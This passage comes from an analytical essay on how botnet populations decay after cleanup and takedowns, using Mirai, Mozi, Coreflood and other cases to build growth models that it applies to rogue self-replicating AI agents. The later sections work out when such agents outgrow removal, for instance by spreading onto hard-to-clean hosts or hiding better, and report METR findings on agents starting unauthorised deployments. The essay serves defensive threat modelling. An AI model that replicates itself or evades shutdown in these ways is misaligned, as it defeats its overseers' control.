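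Neither half-life calculated from the 2016 and 2017 totals predicts this tail. Starting from 100,000 devices in late February 2017, a half-life of 35 days would have left fewer than one by the end of 2018. Even the longer half-life of 99 days would have left only about 30 in May 2020, but Mirai was still one of the main malware families on household devices at that time.

Those counts are more than six years old, but attackers still widely exploit devices with default passwords, the weakness Mirai relied on. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reported this nearly ten years after the source code was released.

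## What takedowns and removal commands do to the counts

Most of the declines described so far were gradual, because owners and internet providers cleaned up machines one at a time. When police or security companies act against a whole botnet at once, the count drops within days. In August 2023 the number of addresses from which Mozi attacked decoy devices run by the security company ESET fell by 89%, according to ESET's *Threat Report H2 2023* (2023). Researchers still counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, and the number was not falling, although many people had taken the 2023 drop for the end of Mozi.

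To interpret figures like these, we need to know what the defenders did. They can seize the botnet's control servers, send the bots a command, or arrest the operators. Each action should affect a different count:

| Action | What it changes | Count that should fall | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers | Operators lose contact with bots, which stay infected | Active control servers | Same day |
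| Commanding bots to stop | Malware stops running but stays on the device | Bots that scan or make contact | Hours to days, as each bot receives the command |
| Commanding bots to delete the malware | The infection ends | Infected devices | Hours to days |
| Arresting operators | Updates and new ways of spreading stop | None at first | Months or years, if at all |

A seizure can also reduce the replication rate, *b*, if the malware needs a server to spread. Mirai's bots only find new victims, and the operator's loader installs the malware. Without the loader, *b* drops to zero and the total falls as fast as infections end, unless a rival botnet takes over the devices.

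Mozi has no such weak point, because every bot carries a copy of the malware and passes it on. Mohammed and colleagues compared it with another botnet that was active in 2025. The other botnet distributed its malware from seven servers, which defenders could plausibly seize in one operation, while Mozi used 165,989 addresses.

### Rustock: a seizure without a removal command

In March 2011 Microsoft led an operation that seized control servers for Rustock, a spam botnet. Known infections worldwide fell from over 1.6 million in late March to a little more than 700,000 in June, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*. The June data end on the 18th, so these counts imply a half-life of about 66 days.

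This is far shorter than Conficker's 77 weeks in the median country, even though defenders had cut off both botnets from their operators. Conficker may have shrunk more slowly because it kept infecting new machines. Microsoft was also offering free cleanup tools and information to Rustock's victims. Microsoft noted that Rustock had shrunk much faster than Waledac, which it had acted against the year before, so two seizures led by the same company can have quite different results.

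The operation shut down only servers in the United States, but infections fell by about 70% in both India and Russia. In the United States they fell from 86,000 to 53,000, a half-life of about 113 days. A bot in India may be controlled by a server in the United States, so shutting down American servers can cut off bots in other countries. Microsoft counted infected addresses, so address churn may explain some of the differences between countries.

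### Coreflood: a command that had to be repeated

Coreflood was a botnet of Windows computers that criminals used for fraud. On 12 April 2011 the US government seized five of its control servers and set up two substitutes, according to a court filing by the Department of Justice. It also took over 29 domain names that the infected computers used to find their control servers. Whenever an infected computer in the US requested instructions, the substitute servers sent a command for Coreflood to stop running.

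The government could do this because Coreflood was old and did not check who had sent a command. Many newer botnets do check, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out. Defenders who seize such a botnet's servers can log its bots, but the bots will ignore their commands.

The stop command left Coreflood installed, so the malware started again each time the computer restarted. It then contacted the substitute server and received another command to stop. The substitute servers therefore had to keep running for as long as the government wanted the bots to stay inactive.

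On 13 April the substitute servers received nearly 800,000 calls from infected computers in the United States, and about a week later they received fewer than 100,000, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. The later count was from 22 April, so the half-life over those nine days was three days or less. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that the number was well under 50,000 by June. If it was just under 100,000 on 22 April, the half-life after that was two months or somewhat less.

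The original 800,000 were calls to the server, although Computable described them as infected computers. A bot calls each time its computer restarts, which can happen several times a day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. The stop command may also have reduced the number of calls, because a running bot can contact its server repeatedly, while a stopped one doesn't contact it until the next restart. If so, part of the drop would have occurred even if nobody had cleaned any computers.

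The government attributed the decline to cleanup. According to the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, Coreflood could no longer update itself to avoid antivirus software, and victims notified by the FBI and internet providers had removed it from thousands of computers. One hospital network had about 2,000 infected computers, so notifying a single victim could lead to many removals.

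Both explanations could plausibly account for the decline over two months, but they seem too slow to account for most of the drop in the first nine days. DNSChanger's victims also received warnings and were about to lose internet access, yet their number took 175 days to halve. The three-day half-life probably reflects the stop command and the government's counting method as well as the removal of infections.

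Malware often survives by changing faster than antivirus companies can learn to recognise it. When a seizure stops the operators from sending new versions, antivirus software catches up and can raise the removal rate, μ, for months afterwards. This only happens on computers that run antivirus software, so a seizure would do little to speed up the cleanup of routers and cameras.

The FBI also removed Coreflood from about 19,000 computers, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011). In June an FBI agent told the court that the decline had levelled off and that the substitute server was using too many resources. Switching off the server would let Coreflood run again on the remaining infected computers. The agent said the criminals still couldn't reach those computers, because the government was keeping the domains. The number of running bots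 would therefore rise without any new infections, and the government would no longer have a server counting them.

### Emotet and PlugX: commands that deleted the malware

In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. German police used the servers to send the bots a replacement program, which immediately cut them off from the operators and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave companies time to check whether Emotet had let in other malware, which the program would not remove.

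The US authorities said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers over nine and a half months. The command presumably cleaned fewer than that, since many owners would have removed the malware earlier. In November 2021 another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet, and by March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 bots. The command had no effect on these infections because they began after it ran.

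One version of the spying malware PlugX copies itself onto USB sticks. In September 2023, the security company Sekoia took over the IP address of a control server that the attackers had abandoned. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it every day, and about 2.5 million contacted it over six months. This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have cleaned the computers remotely, but it left the decision about whether to do so to each country's authorities.

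France began a PlugX cleanup in July 2024. By January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, roughly one for every 20 addresses that had been contacting the server each day worldwide. Most of the infections were in other countries, where an American court order didn't apply. The command also couldn't clean infected USB sticks that weren't plugged in, and these could reinfect computers later.

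### Mozi after the arrests

Chinese police arrested Mozi's alleged makers in mid-2021. The company that helped find them expected the botnet to survive because its bots communicate directly with one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozi Botnet Likely Killed by Its Creators*. *Mozi infections will slightly decrease but it will stay alive* (Paganini, 2021) reported that the botnet was still spreading that September.

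ESET's decoys, or honeypots, recorded almost 500,000 new bots between January and April 2022. The number fell to 383,000 in the next four months and 289,000 in the last four of the year. If the decline was exponential, the number of new bots was halving about every ten months.

The size of the botnet changed much less. Böck and colleagues counted an average of 20,672 unique addresses a day between July 2022 and February 2023, or 17,125 bots by the peak method, which corrects for address churn. The population fell by 1.3 bots a day, or less than 2% over the eight months. ESET's totals cover four months each, so they depend heavily on how often bots changed address or disappeared and came back. These totals can fall even if the number of devices infected at any one time stays the same.

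In the same eight months, one Russian provider appears to have carried out a large cleanup. Its network had up to 4,671 Mozi bots and suddenly lost almost all of them on 7 December 2022. The researchers suspect that the provider quarantined its customers or patched their routers. About 20 bots from Hajime, the other botnet in the study, stayed active in the same network, so the provider hadn't gone offline. The worldwide population hardly changed over the study because infections grew in other networks.

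The arrests therefore seem to have had little effect on the number of infected devices. They may have prevented growth, since nobody added new exploits afterwards, but we cannot observe what the makers would otherwise have done.

### The kill switch

Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. These two countries had hosted most of the infected devices. On 27 September ESET found the cause, a control message with a command to download an update. Whoever was responsible had sent it to each available bot eight times.

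The update stopped the original malware, replaced it and set itself to restart after every reboot. It lacked Mozi's ability to spread. ESET also found that it disabled remote-login services and blocked access to various ports. An ESET researcher explained in Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* that this made the device harder to reinfect, even after a reboot.

Unlike Coreflood, Mozi checked a digital signature on its commands, so defenders without the private keys could not have sent the update. The sender had the keys, and ESET concluded that it was either the botnet's makers or Chinese police who had forced the makers to cooperate.

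Bots attacked ESET's honeypots from 89% fewer addresses, so the figure measures the decline in bots still trying to spread. The update left its own program on each device, but that program couldn't attack anything, so it makes sense to count those devices as removed from the botnet.

The kill-switch command could only affect devices that were infected and reachable when someone sent it. In 2025 Mozi's bots were passing around five old instruction files, none of which was the kill switch. A device that caught Mozi in September 2023 would have stayed infected until something else removed it. Treating the drop as a continuing rate would therefore greatly overstate the later decay. If the drop took three days, the formula for γ would give 0.74 a day, a half-life of just under one day, which implies that a botnet of 20,000 would be extinct within two weeks.

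### Counting the survivors

Mohammed and colleagues observed Mozi for ten months in 2025. They set up about 2,300 unused addresses to accept connections, so that bots would send their exploits and the researchers could confirm that the attacker was using Mozi. For about four months they also ran a scraper that queried known bots every five minutes for the addresses of others. A network telescope of about 65,000 addresses recorded scans without answering them.

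The scraper found many more hosts than the decoy addresses that accepted connections did. Of the 172,706 hosts the decoys did not record, all but 6,065 had sent traffic to the larger telescope. The small set of decoys therefore missed most of the botnet even though nearly all of it was scanning. ESET's 89% figure could still be right if its honeypots detected the same share of the bots before and after the drop.

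The 2025 average of 12,501 hosts a day is better compared with the earlier figure of 20,672 daily addresses, which would mean that Mozi had shrunk by about 40%. The researchers instead describe their average as in line with the roughly 17,000 hosts that Böck and colleagues had found in 2022 and with estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 for 2019. But the 2022 figure, 17,125, was the peak count, while the 2025 figure seems to be the number of distinct hosts over a whole day.

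Even the 40% figure is uncertain. Böck and colleagues used three crawlers, while the 2025 team used one to avoid disturbing the network. The 2025 team acknowledges that using one crawler made finding bots slower, so they may have missed more of them. Taken at face value, the two counts give a half-life of about three and a half years between late 2022 and mid-2025, even though a kill switch was used during that period.

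An 89% drop from 20,672 would have left about 2,300 bots. There are several ways to get from there to 12,501:

- The kill switch may have reached fewer bots than ESET's figure suggests, if bots that attacked its honeypots were unusually likely to receive the command.
- Infected devices may have been offline in August and started spreading Mozi again later.
- The survivors may have infected new devices.

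The survivors would have needed *b* to exceed μ by only about 0.3 percentage points a day to grow from 2,300 to 12,501 between August 2023 and March 2025. Nobody measured Mozi in the same way before the kill switch, just after it and in 2025, so we can't tell how much of the later count was regrowth.

The total stayed fairly steady during the 2025 study, but the counts for some countries changed a lot. Around 3 September, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where one provider went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014, an increase equal to about 8% of the average daily count. Neither address churn nor new malware seemed to explain the rise. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices.

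### How many infections begin each day

If the number of bots is steady, we can estimate how many new ones appear each day from how long they last:

new bots per day = number active at once / mean lifetime in days

The calculation has to use the mean lifetime. Using the median of 10.44 hours would give far too many new bots, because the median doesn't account for the minority that last for weeks and make up much of the population at any moment.

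The mean in 2025 was 48.82 hours, or 2.03 days. Dividing 12,501 by 2.03 gives about 6,100 new bots a day. But a daily count includes bots that were active for only part of the day, so the number active at once must be smaller. We can correct for this in the same way as for address churn, by adding the one-day window to the lifetime:

new bots per day = 12,501 / (2.03 + 1) ≈ 4,100

In that case about 8,400 bots were active at once, and 49% of them disappeared each day. The total held steady, so the replication rate must also have been about 49% a day. The net rate of decline, γ, was therefore close to zero, even though μ appeared to be very high.

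The number of identifiers provides a rough check. Mohammed and colleagues collected about 350,000 in about four months, or nearly 3,000 a day. The true number could be higher, because some short-lived bots probably disappeared before the scraper found them. For the earlier study by Böck and colleagues, the same formula gives about 9,500 new identifiers a day, but they observed 12,141. The formula can be wrong by a fifth or more, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

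All these figures count Mozi's identifiers, which change at every restart. The 4,100 therefore includes restarts, reinfections and first-time infections.

Restarts probably account for most of it, as they did in the earlier study. This is how much the removal rate would change if they made up different shares of the total:

| Share of new identifiers caused by restarts | Infections beginning per day | Mean time a device stays infected | μ (per day) |
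|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,100 | 2 days | 49% |
| Half | 2,060 | 4 days | 25% |
| Nine in ten | 410 | 20 days | 5% |
| 99 in 100 | 41 | 203 days | 0.5% |

The daily count and γ are the same in every row, so researchers can't tell which row is right unless they can recognise a device after it restarts. Until they can, the Mozi data aren't good evidence that defenders remove even 5% of infections each day, let alone half.

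### Why a botnet can recover from a large drop

A command that removes 89% of a botnet doesn't change how long the remaining infections last. The remaining population then grows if *b* is larger than μ for the survivors and shrinks if *b* is smaller.

In the epidemic model, *b* depends on the number of uninfected vulnerable devices. Mozi's size was nearly steady before the kill switch, so *b* and μ were about equal. If the command had only deleted the malware, all the cleaned devices would have become vulnerable again. The remaining bots would have had many more targets, *b* would have risen above μ, and the botnet would have started growing back towards its old size.

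The actual kill switch also blocked ports, which should have kept most of the cleaned devices from being reinfected. The surviving bots would then have had about as many targets as before, so *b* would have stayed close to μ and the botnet would have stayed small. But people keep connecting vulnerable devices, and with fewer bots scanning, each new device is likely to stay uninfected for longer. These devices accumulate until they push *b* above μ again. Some owners may also have undone the protection by resetting their routers.

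This model is simple, but it fits a botnet that fell sharply in 2023 and was fairly large and steady by 2025. It also suggests that hardening a device helps more than just cleaning it. In the lab, devices infected with Mirai still had weak passwords after a reboot, and most were reinfected within an hour.

A botnet can regrow without anyone directing it. Mohammed and colleagues found no sign of new orders, although they warn that the makers could take control again. They also identified 83 bots that stayed active throughout and appeared in the peer lists of 71% of the others. Removing these 83 might make it harder for the other bots to find one another and pass on instructions, but the count of infected devices would at first fall by only 83, and the rest could keep scanning for new victims.

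### Aisuru: control servers and infected devices

Aisuru is a descendant of Mirai that infects routers, video recorders and other household devices. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down control servers belonging to Aisuru, a related botnet called Kimwolf, and others. Only 9% of Aisuru's reported server addresses stayed active afterwards, according to Censys. But within four months the total number of reported servers was more than double its level before the takedown.

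A server count measures how much infrastructure the operators have, so its 91% fall and later rise to twice the original level don't show that the botnet shrank and grew by the same proportions. Suppose 100 servers control a million infected devices and the police seize 91 of the servers. The devices are still infected. If the operators then rent enough new servers to have 200, the server count has fallen by 91% and then risen to twice its original level, while the number of infected devices may not have changed. Operators can replace a server much faster than they can infect thousands of routers.

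The reported numbers may not be accurate even for servers. They come from ThreatFox, a public database where volunteers submit addresses. Censys warns that the database can contain false reports and that researchers may have looked harder for some servers than for others. A well-publicised takedown could lead people to report more servers.

The evidence on device numbers is more direct for Kimwolf, which mainly infects Android devices. Nokia's Deepfield team, which took part in the operation, reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices attacking each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million, even though record-breaking attacks became less common.

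The number of infected devices may have grown less than eightfold, because the count leaves out infected devices that receive no attack orders on a given day, and 20 competing groups may use their bots more often than one group did. Still, the increase in the count makes it hard to argue that the takedown removed most of the infections. Attack traffic from Brazil replaced much of the traffic that had come from the United States, so a count limited to American devices could have fallen sharply while the worldwide count rose.

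Censys also counted devices that exposed Android Debug Bridge, the remote-control service that Kimwolf exploits. The number fell by more than 500 immediately after the takedown and later returned to nearly the level of a year earlier. These devices are only possible targets, since some may require a login that keeps Kimwolf out. Still, the operators of the successor botnets had about as many devices to try to infect as before. The arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf, which the FBI announced in May 2026, would not have secured any of these devices.

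## Putting removal rates into a growth model

A botnet recovers from a takedown if the surviving bots replicate faster than defenders and owners remove them. The same arithmetic applies to any population that copies itself, including rogue AI agents. If *I* agents are running, each produces *b* new ones a day, and each has a chance μ of removal per day, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*b* − μ) × *I*

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ e^((*b* − μ)*t*)

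where *I*₀ is the starting number. The population grows if *b* is larger than μ and shrinks if it is smaller.

Doubling times make this easier to picture. With no removal, the population doubles every 0.693/*b* days. With no replication, it halves every 0.693/μ days. It therefore grows only if its doubling time without removal is shorter than the removal half-life. With both processes running,

1 / actual doubling time = 1 / doubling time without removal − 1 / removal half-life

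A population that would double every 10 days without removals doubles every 20 days if the removal half-life is 20 days. If the removal half-life is 5 days, the population halves every 10 days.

### A worked case

Suppose a population of agents would double every 30 days without removal, so *b* is 0.0231 a day. This is an assumption, chosen for illustration. Here is what happens to 1,000 agents under two of the botnet rates:

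| Removal rate used | μ (per day) | Result | Agents after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Doubles every 30 days | 4.6 million |
| Conficker's decline in the median country, taken as removal | 0.0013 | Doubles every 32 days | 2.9 million |
| Mirai without any notice to customers, over 14 days | 0.096 | Halves every 9.5 days | None |

Removing agents at Conficker's rate barely slows their growth. After a year, the population is 37% smaller than it would have been without removals, the same percentage by which Conficker shrank, and the agents make up that difference in about three weeks. At Mirai's rate, the expected number of agents falls below one in a little over three months.

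The Conficker figure from Asghari and colleagues is 0.009 per week, so it must be divided by seven for use in a daily model. For a population that would double every 30 days without removals, entering 0.009 as a daily rate gives a doubling time of 49 days instead of 32.

### Removal rates and net rates

The two botnet rates in the worked case are different quantities. Mirai's 0.096 is a removal rate, from following individual customers. Conficker's 0.0013 is a net rate, from the falling total, and it equals μ only if the worm had stopped spreading. These are the main measured values, converted to daily rates:

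| Measurement | Rate per day | Half-life | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, median country | 0.0013 | 77 weeks | Net |
| Conficker, Hong Kong, 2019–2024 | 0.0007 | 135 weeks | Net |
| DNSChanger, 2011–2012 | 0.0040 | 175 days | Net |
| Rustock, after the server seizure | 0.0105 | 66 days | Net |
| Mirai worldwide, from September 2016 | 0.0070 | 99 days | Net |
| Mirai worldwide, from the November 2016 peak | 0.020 | 35 days | Net |
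| Mirai, one European provider's total | 0.004 | about 6 months | Net |
| Mirai, same provider, no notice, over 14 days | 0.096 | 7.2 days | Removal |
| Mirai, same provider, quarantine, over 14 days | 0.18 | 3.8 days | Removal |
| QSnatch, over 180 days | 0.0067 | 104 days | Removal |
| Mozi, 2022–2023 | close to 0 | decades | Net |
| Mozi identifiers, 2025 | 0.49 | 1.4 days | Removal, but includes restarts |

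The main mistake is to use a net rate as μ. Because γ is μ − *b* for the botnet, subtracting it from the agents' replication rate gives

*b* (agents) − γ (botnet) = *b* (agents) + *b* (botnet) − μ (botnet)

The model now counts growth in the agent population twice, because it adds the botnet's new infections to the agents' own replication.

The European provider's Mirai total fell by about 0.004 a day, but the removal rate on the same network was 0.096 a day. In the worked case, the agents double every 36 days if we use the first figure as μ, and halve every 9.5 days if we use the second. The mistake is even larger with Mozi. Its total hardly changed, so a modeller who used the net rate would conclude that infected devices are almost never cleaned.

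The result of the worked case would reverse only if Conficker's true μ exceeded 0.0231. At that value, each infected computer would have been infecting another about every 46 days throughout the decline. That seems high for a worm that was running out of vulnerable computers, but the sinkhole counts alone can't rule it out.

The last row of the table leads to the opposite error because it counts restarts as removals. It comes from the Mozi identifiers that Mohammed and colleagues tracked. Entering 0.49 as μ would make the number of agents halve every day and a half, although many of the "removed" devices still had the malware.

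### When hosts run out

Exponential growth stops when few suitable machines are left. Epidemic models describe this by sorting machines, or hosts, into groups. Let *N* be the total number of hosts and *b*₀ the replication rate when nearly all of them are free.

In the **SIS model** (susceptible–infected–susceptible), a cleaned host can be infected again:

d*I*/d*t* = *b*₀*I*(1 − *I*/*N*) − μ*I*

As the free hosts run out, the actual replication rate, *b*₀(1 − *I*/*N*), falls until it equals μ. The population then levels off at *N*(1 − μ/*b*₀).

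In the **SIR model** (susceptible–infected–removed), a cleaned host is immune or gone for good. If *S* is the number of susceptible hosts and *R* the number removed,

d*S*/d*t* = −*b*₀*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = *b*₀*SI*/*N* − μ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = μ*I*

In the SIR model, the infection rises, peaks and dies out because it uses up its hosts. If *b*₀ is twice μ, it peaks at about 15% of hosts and infects about 80% of them in total before it disappears. In the SIS model with the same rates, the infection settles at half of all hosts.

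Rebooting a Mirai device is close to the SIS case, because the weak password remains and the device can be reinfected. Mozi's kill switch was closer to SIR, because it also blocked ports. With the same replication and removal rates, an infection can last indefinitely under SIS but eventually ends under SIR.

In both models, as before, the population grows while nearly all hosts are free if *b*₀ exceeds μ. The limit on hosts determines how large the population gets. In the worked case with Conficker's rate, the SIS population would eventually occupy 94% of the available hosts, compared with about 45% if μ were 0.0128.

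Real removal rates also change over time. *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, 2016) fitted an SIS model to Conficker's worldwide count. The model kept the spreading rate constant, because the worm's code had hardly changed, but let removal speed up or slow down. The fitted removal rate started very low, rose sharply and then levelled off.

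It would be risky to take that curve as a measurement of μ. The researchers tried versions with more or less flexible removal curves, and the estimated spreading rate depended heavily on the choice:

| Flexibility of the removal curve | Estimated *b*₀ (per day) | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| Medium (the version they preferred) | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| High | 0.004 | 0.99 |

In the preferred version, the published coefficients also give a negative removal rate for roughly the first 37 weeks. Removal can't be negative, so the curve must partly reflect the worm's early growth. The ordinary SIR model, which rules out reinfection, fitted the worldwide count just as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.99. Märtens and colleagues acknowledge that very different rates can fit the same counts, the problem that had led Asghari and colleagues to reject epidemic models.

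### Machines that are switched off at night

Dagon and colleagues noticed that the number of bots connecting to their sinkholes rose and fell every day, presumably because people turned their computers off at night. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, saw a similar daily pattern in Conficker's scanning, which peaked between 2 and 3 pm UTC.

To include this in the SIR model, Dagon and colleagues let α be the fraction of computers online at a given time. For a single time zone, the equation becomes

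d*I*/d*t* = βα²*SI* − μα*I*

The first term contains α twice because an infection requires both the attacking computer and its target to be online, while the second contains it only once because, in the model, a removal requires only the infected computer to be online.

Switching computers off therefore slows spreading more than it slows removal. If all computers are online for 12 hours and 40% are online for the other 12, the average of α is 0.70, so removal falls by 30%, and the average of α² is 0.58, so replication falls by 42%. A population whose replication rate had been up to 20% above its removal rate would stop growing.

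To cover the whole internet, the model treats each time zone as a group that can infect all the others. Dagon and colleagues tested a version with three groups, North America, Europe and Asia, on a botnet of about 350,000 computers. This version matched the daily rise and fall in Europe much better than the ordinary SIR model did. They also fitted the model to one botnet and used it to predict two others that exploited the same security hole. The predictions matched the daily rhythm well in Europe and less well elsewhere, but the model couldn't predict the size of either botnet.

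The time of day matters most for malware that spreads over several hours. In a simulation with 360,000 vulnerable computers, a worm released at noon UTC infected the most computers in its first six hours. Dagon and colleagues note that timing makes little difference to a worm that takes at least several days. Average daily rates are enough for a population of agents that doubles every 30 days.

Those averages should not get a second correction for night-time. The Mirai trial measured removal over calendar days, so its 0.096 already includes the hours when devices were off. Dagon's equation would also be wrong for Mirai because it assumes that a computer switched off at night is still infected in the morning, which isn't true of a Mirai device.

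### Repeated takedowns

Takedowns remove many agents at once instead of a few each day. If each takedown removes a fraction *f* of the population, and one happens every *T* days, the average removal rate is

μ (takedowns) = −ln(1 − *f*) / *T*

Removing 90% every 180 days gives an average removal rate of 2.303/180, or 0.0128 a day. In the worked case, *b* is higher, at 0.0231 a day, so the population still grows, with an average doubling time of 67 days.

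The reason is that 180 days is long enough for six doublings:

| Time | Agents just before the takedown | Agents just after |
|---|---|---|
| Day 180 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| Day 360 | 410,000 | 41,000 |
| Day 540 | 2.6 million | 260,000 |

The population is 6.4 times larger after each takedown than after the one before, even though each takedown looks very successful. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove 90% of the population about every 100 days or 98.4% every 180 days.

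Ecologists have studied the same problem in animal populations that suffer occasional disasters. Lande's *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* uses a long-run growth rate that includes the effects of random events. For takedowns of varying size, calculating this rate means averaging the logarithms of the fractions of agents that survive, because the average percentage removed isn't enough. Ignoring regrowth, two takedowns of 90% leave 1% of the original agents. One of 99% and one of 81% also average 90%, but leave 0.19%.

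Other removals add to the rate. If owners also removed agents at Conficker's rate, the total μ would be about 0.0141, and the population would still grow. The formula assumes that every takedown works equally well. If the first takedown removes the easiest targets, the second may remove much less than 90% of what is left.

### When small populations die out by chance

The growth equation gives an average, but a population that starts with one agent can end at once if someone removes that agent before it copies itself. Let *q* be the probability that one agent and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing that happens to the agent is either removal, with probability μ/(*b* + μ), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + μ). After copying, there are two agents, and both of their lines have to die out. So

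*q* = μ/(*b* + μ) + *b*/(*b* + μ) × *q*²

When *b* is larger than μ, the solution is *q* = μ/*b*. For a population that starts with *n* agents, all *n* lines have to end:

probability of extinction = (μ/*b*)^*n*

*Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* gives the same result for the early stage of an epidemic. If *b* is equal to or smaller than μ, extinction is certain. With *b* at 0.0231, the probabilities are:

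| μ (per day) | 1 agent at the start | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 5.6% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.0128 | 55% | 0.3% | almost zero |
| 0.020 | 87% | 24% | almost zero |

Chance can help defenders when a population is very small, but it helps little once the population grows, unless *b* and μ are nearly equal. Allen explains in a chapter on random epidemic models that chance eventually ends every infection in models with a limited number of hosts, even when the ordinary equations show it lasting forever. For a botnet of thousands of devices, that could take far too long to help defenders.

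The formula also requires each agent's line of copies to survive or die out independently of the others, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* points out for disease outbreaks. Removals often break this assumption. For example, a Russian provider seems to have removed thousands of Mozi bots in one day. Conficker's count, however, followed a smooth curve, which Asghari and colleagues take as a sign that owners cleaned their machines at different times.

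Suppose all the agents run under a single account, and there is a 0.0128 chance per day that someone closes it. Each agent faces the same risk as in the middle row of the table, but now they all disappear together. The population has only a 0.9% chance of lasting a year, whether it starts with one agent or 100, and it will certainly disappear eventually. Yet its *average* size still grows. Starting from one agent, the average after a year is about 43, which is a poor forecast because more than 99% of such populations are gone by then and the rest have about 4,600 agents each.

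Correlated removal can also make extinction less likely. If a takedown gives each of ten agents an independent 90% chance of removal, it removes all ten about 35% of the time. If it instead shuts down one provider that hosts nine of them, the tenth always survives. To estimate the risk of extinction, we need to know which agents would be removed together, which botnet removal rates don't measure.

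### What would reverse the result

Whether a small population can grow depends on *b* and μ. Changing the starting number or the supply of hosts may change how large it gets, or whether it survives its first weeks, but not which rate is larger. This table varies both rates:

| Doubling time without removal | μ = 0.0013 (Conficker, net rate) | μ = 0.0067 (QSnatch) | μ = 0.0128 (90% takedown every 180 days) | μ = 0.096 (Mirai, no notice) |
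|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | doubles in 3.0 days | doubles in 3.1 days | doubles in 3.2 days | doubles in 5.1 days |
| 30 days | doubles in 32 days | doubles in 42 days | doubles in 67 days | halves in 9.5 days |
| 180 days | doubles in 270 days | halves in 240 days | halves in 78 days | halves in 7.5 days |

None of these removal rates would shrink a population that doubles every three days without removal, but all except Conficker's would shrink one that doubles every six months. The choice of botnet matters most for doubling times between these two, where the uncertainty about *b* matters just as much. At Mirai's removal rate, the population grows if its doubling time without removal is below 7.2 days.

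All these results assume that μ is the same for every agent and never changes. If μ differs between hosts, the population's size over time depends on where the new copies go. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 agents run on hosts with Mirai's removal rate and 100 on hosts with Conficker's. The average μ is 0.087, almost four times *b*, and the population would halve about every 11 days if that average stayed the same.

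If each copy runs on the same kind of host as its parent, the population falls from 1,000 to about 285 after 36 days. By then, most of the remaining agents are on the hosts that are hard to clean, where their number doubles every 32 days. The total is back to 1,000 after about three and a half months.

If each new copy has a one-in-ten chance of landing on a hard-to-clean host, the population still grows in the long run but takes more than a year to double. An agent on a hard-to-clean host lasts 778 days on average and makes 18 copies. About 1.8 of those land on other hard-to-clean hosts, which is enough to keep the population growing even though most copies soon disappear.

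When new agents have different lifetimes in this way, the test for growth is

*b* × mean lifetime > 1

The left side is the average number of copies an agent makes before it is removed. The test also works if each agent's removal rate changes with age, provided its copying rate stays constant. Using the median lifetime instead of the mean could be badly misleading. For Mozi identifiers, treating the median of 10.44 hours as the half-life of a constant removal rate would give a μ of 1.6 a day, over three times the 0.49 a day calculated from the mean.

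The mean is hard to measure because it depends on the longest infections, which are often still present when a study ends. In the Mirai trial, 26% of the infections in the no-notice group remained after 14 days. Adding up the area under the published survival curve, we estimate that the average infection lasted about 5.5 days within that period. The rest of the mean depends on how long the remaining 26% lasted afterwards:

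| Half-life of the remaining infections | Mean lifetime | Copies per agent when *b* = 0.0231 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, the rough rate late in the trial | 11 days | 0.25 | Shrinks |
| 100 days | 43 days | 1.0 | Stays level |
| 77 weeks, as for Conficker | 208 days | 4.8 | Grows |

In the worked case, applying Mirai's removal rate made the number of agents halve every 9.5 days. That result is reasonable for the first two weeks, but a 14-day trial can't show whether the decline would continue. The decline would stop if the most persistent infections had a half-life of 100 days, and QSnatch infections had a half-life of about 104 days over six months.

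Removal may also become less effective for every agent at once, for instance if the agents get better at hiding. Suppose μ starts at 0.096 and halves every 90 days. After about 185 days it falls below *b*, and the population starts growing again. A population that started with 1,000 agents would by then have an expected size of about six, and might well die out by chance. One that started with 100,000 would have about 560 left and would almost certainly recover.

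## Whether the rates apply to rogue AI agents

The growth model needs a replication rate and a removal rate. Almost all the evidence on rogue AI agents so far is about replication, and most of it comes from laboratories. Botnet data could supply the removal rate only if the agents ran on similar machines and disappeared for similar reasons.

### What researchers have found so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described rogue replication as a separate class of threat in 2024, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. METR studied a smaller version of the problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had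 the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. μ would therefore have been high once staff started looking. The finding is less informative about how long agents would last before anyone looked. It also applies to computers that one company controls, and no single owner could order a search of thousands of strangers' machines. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

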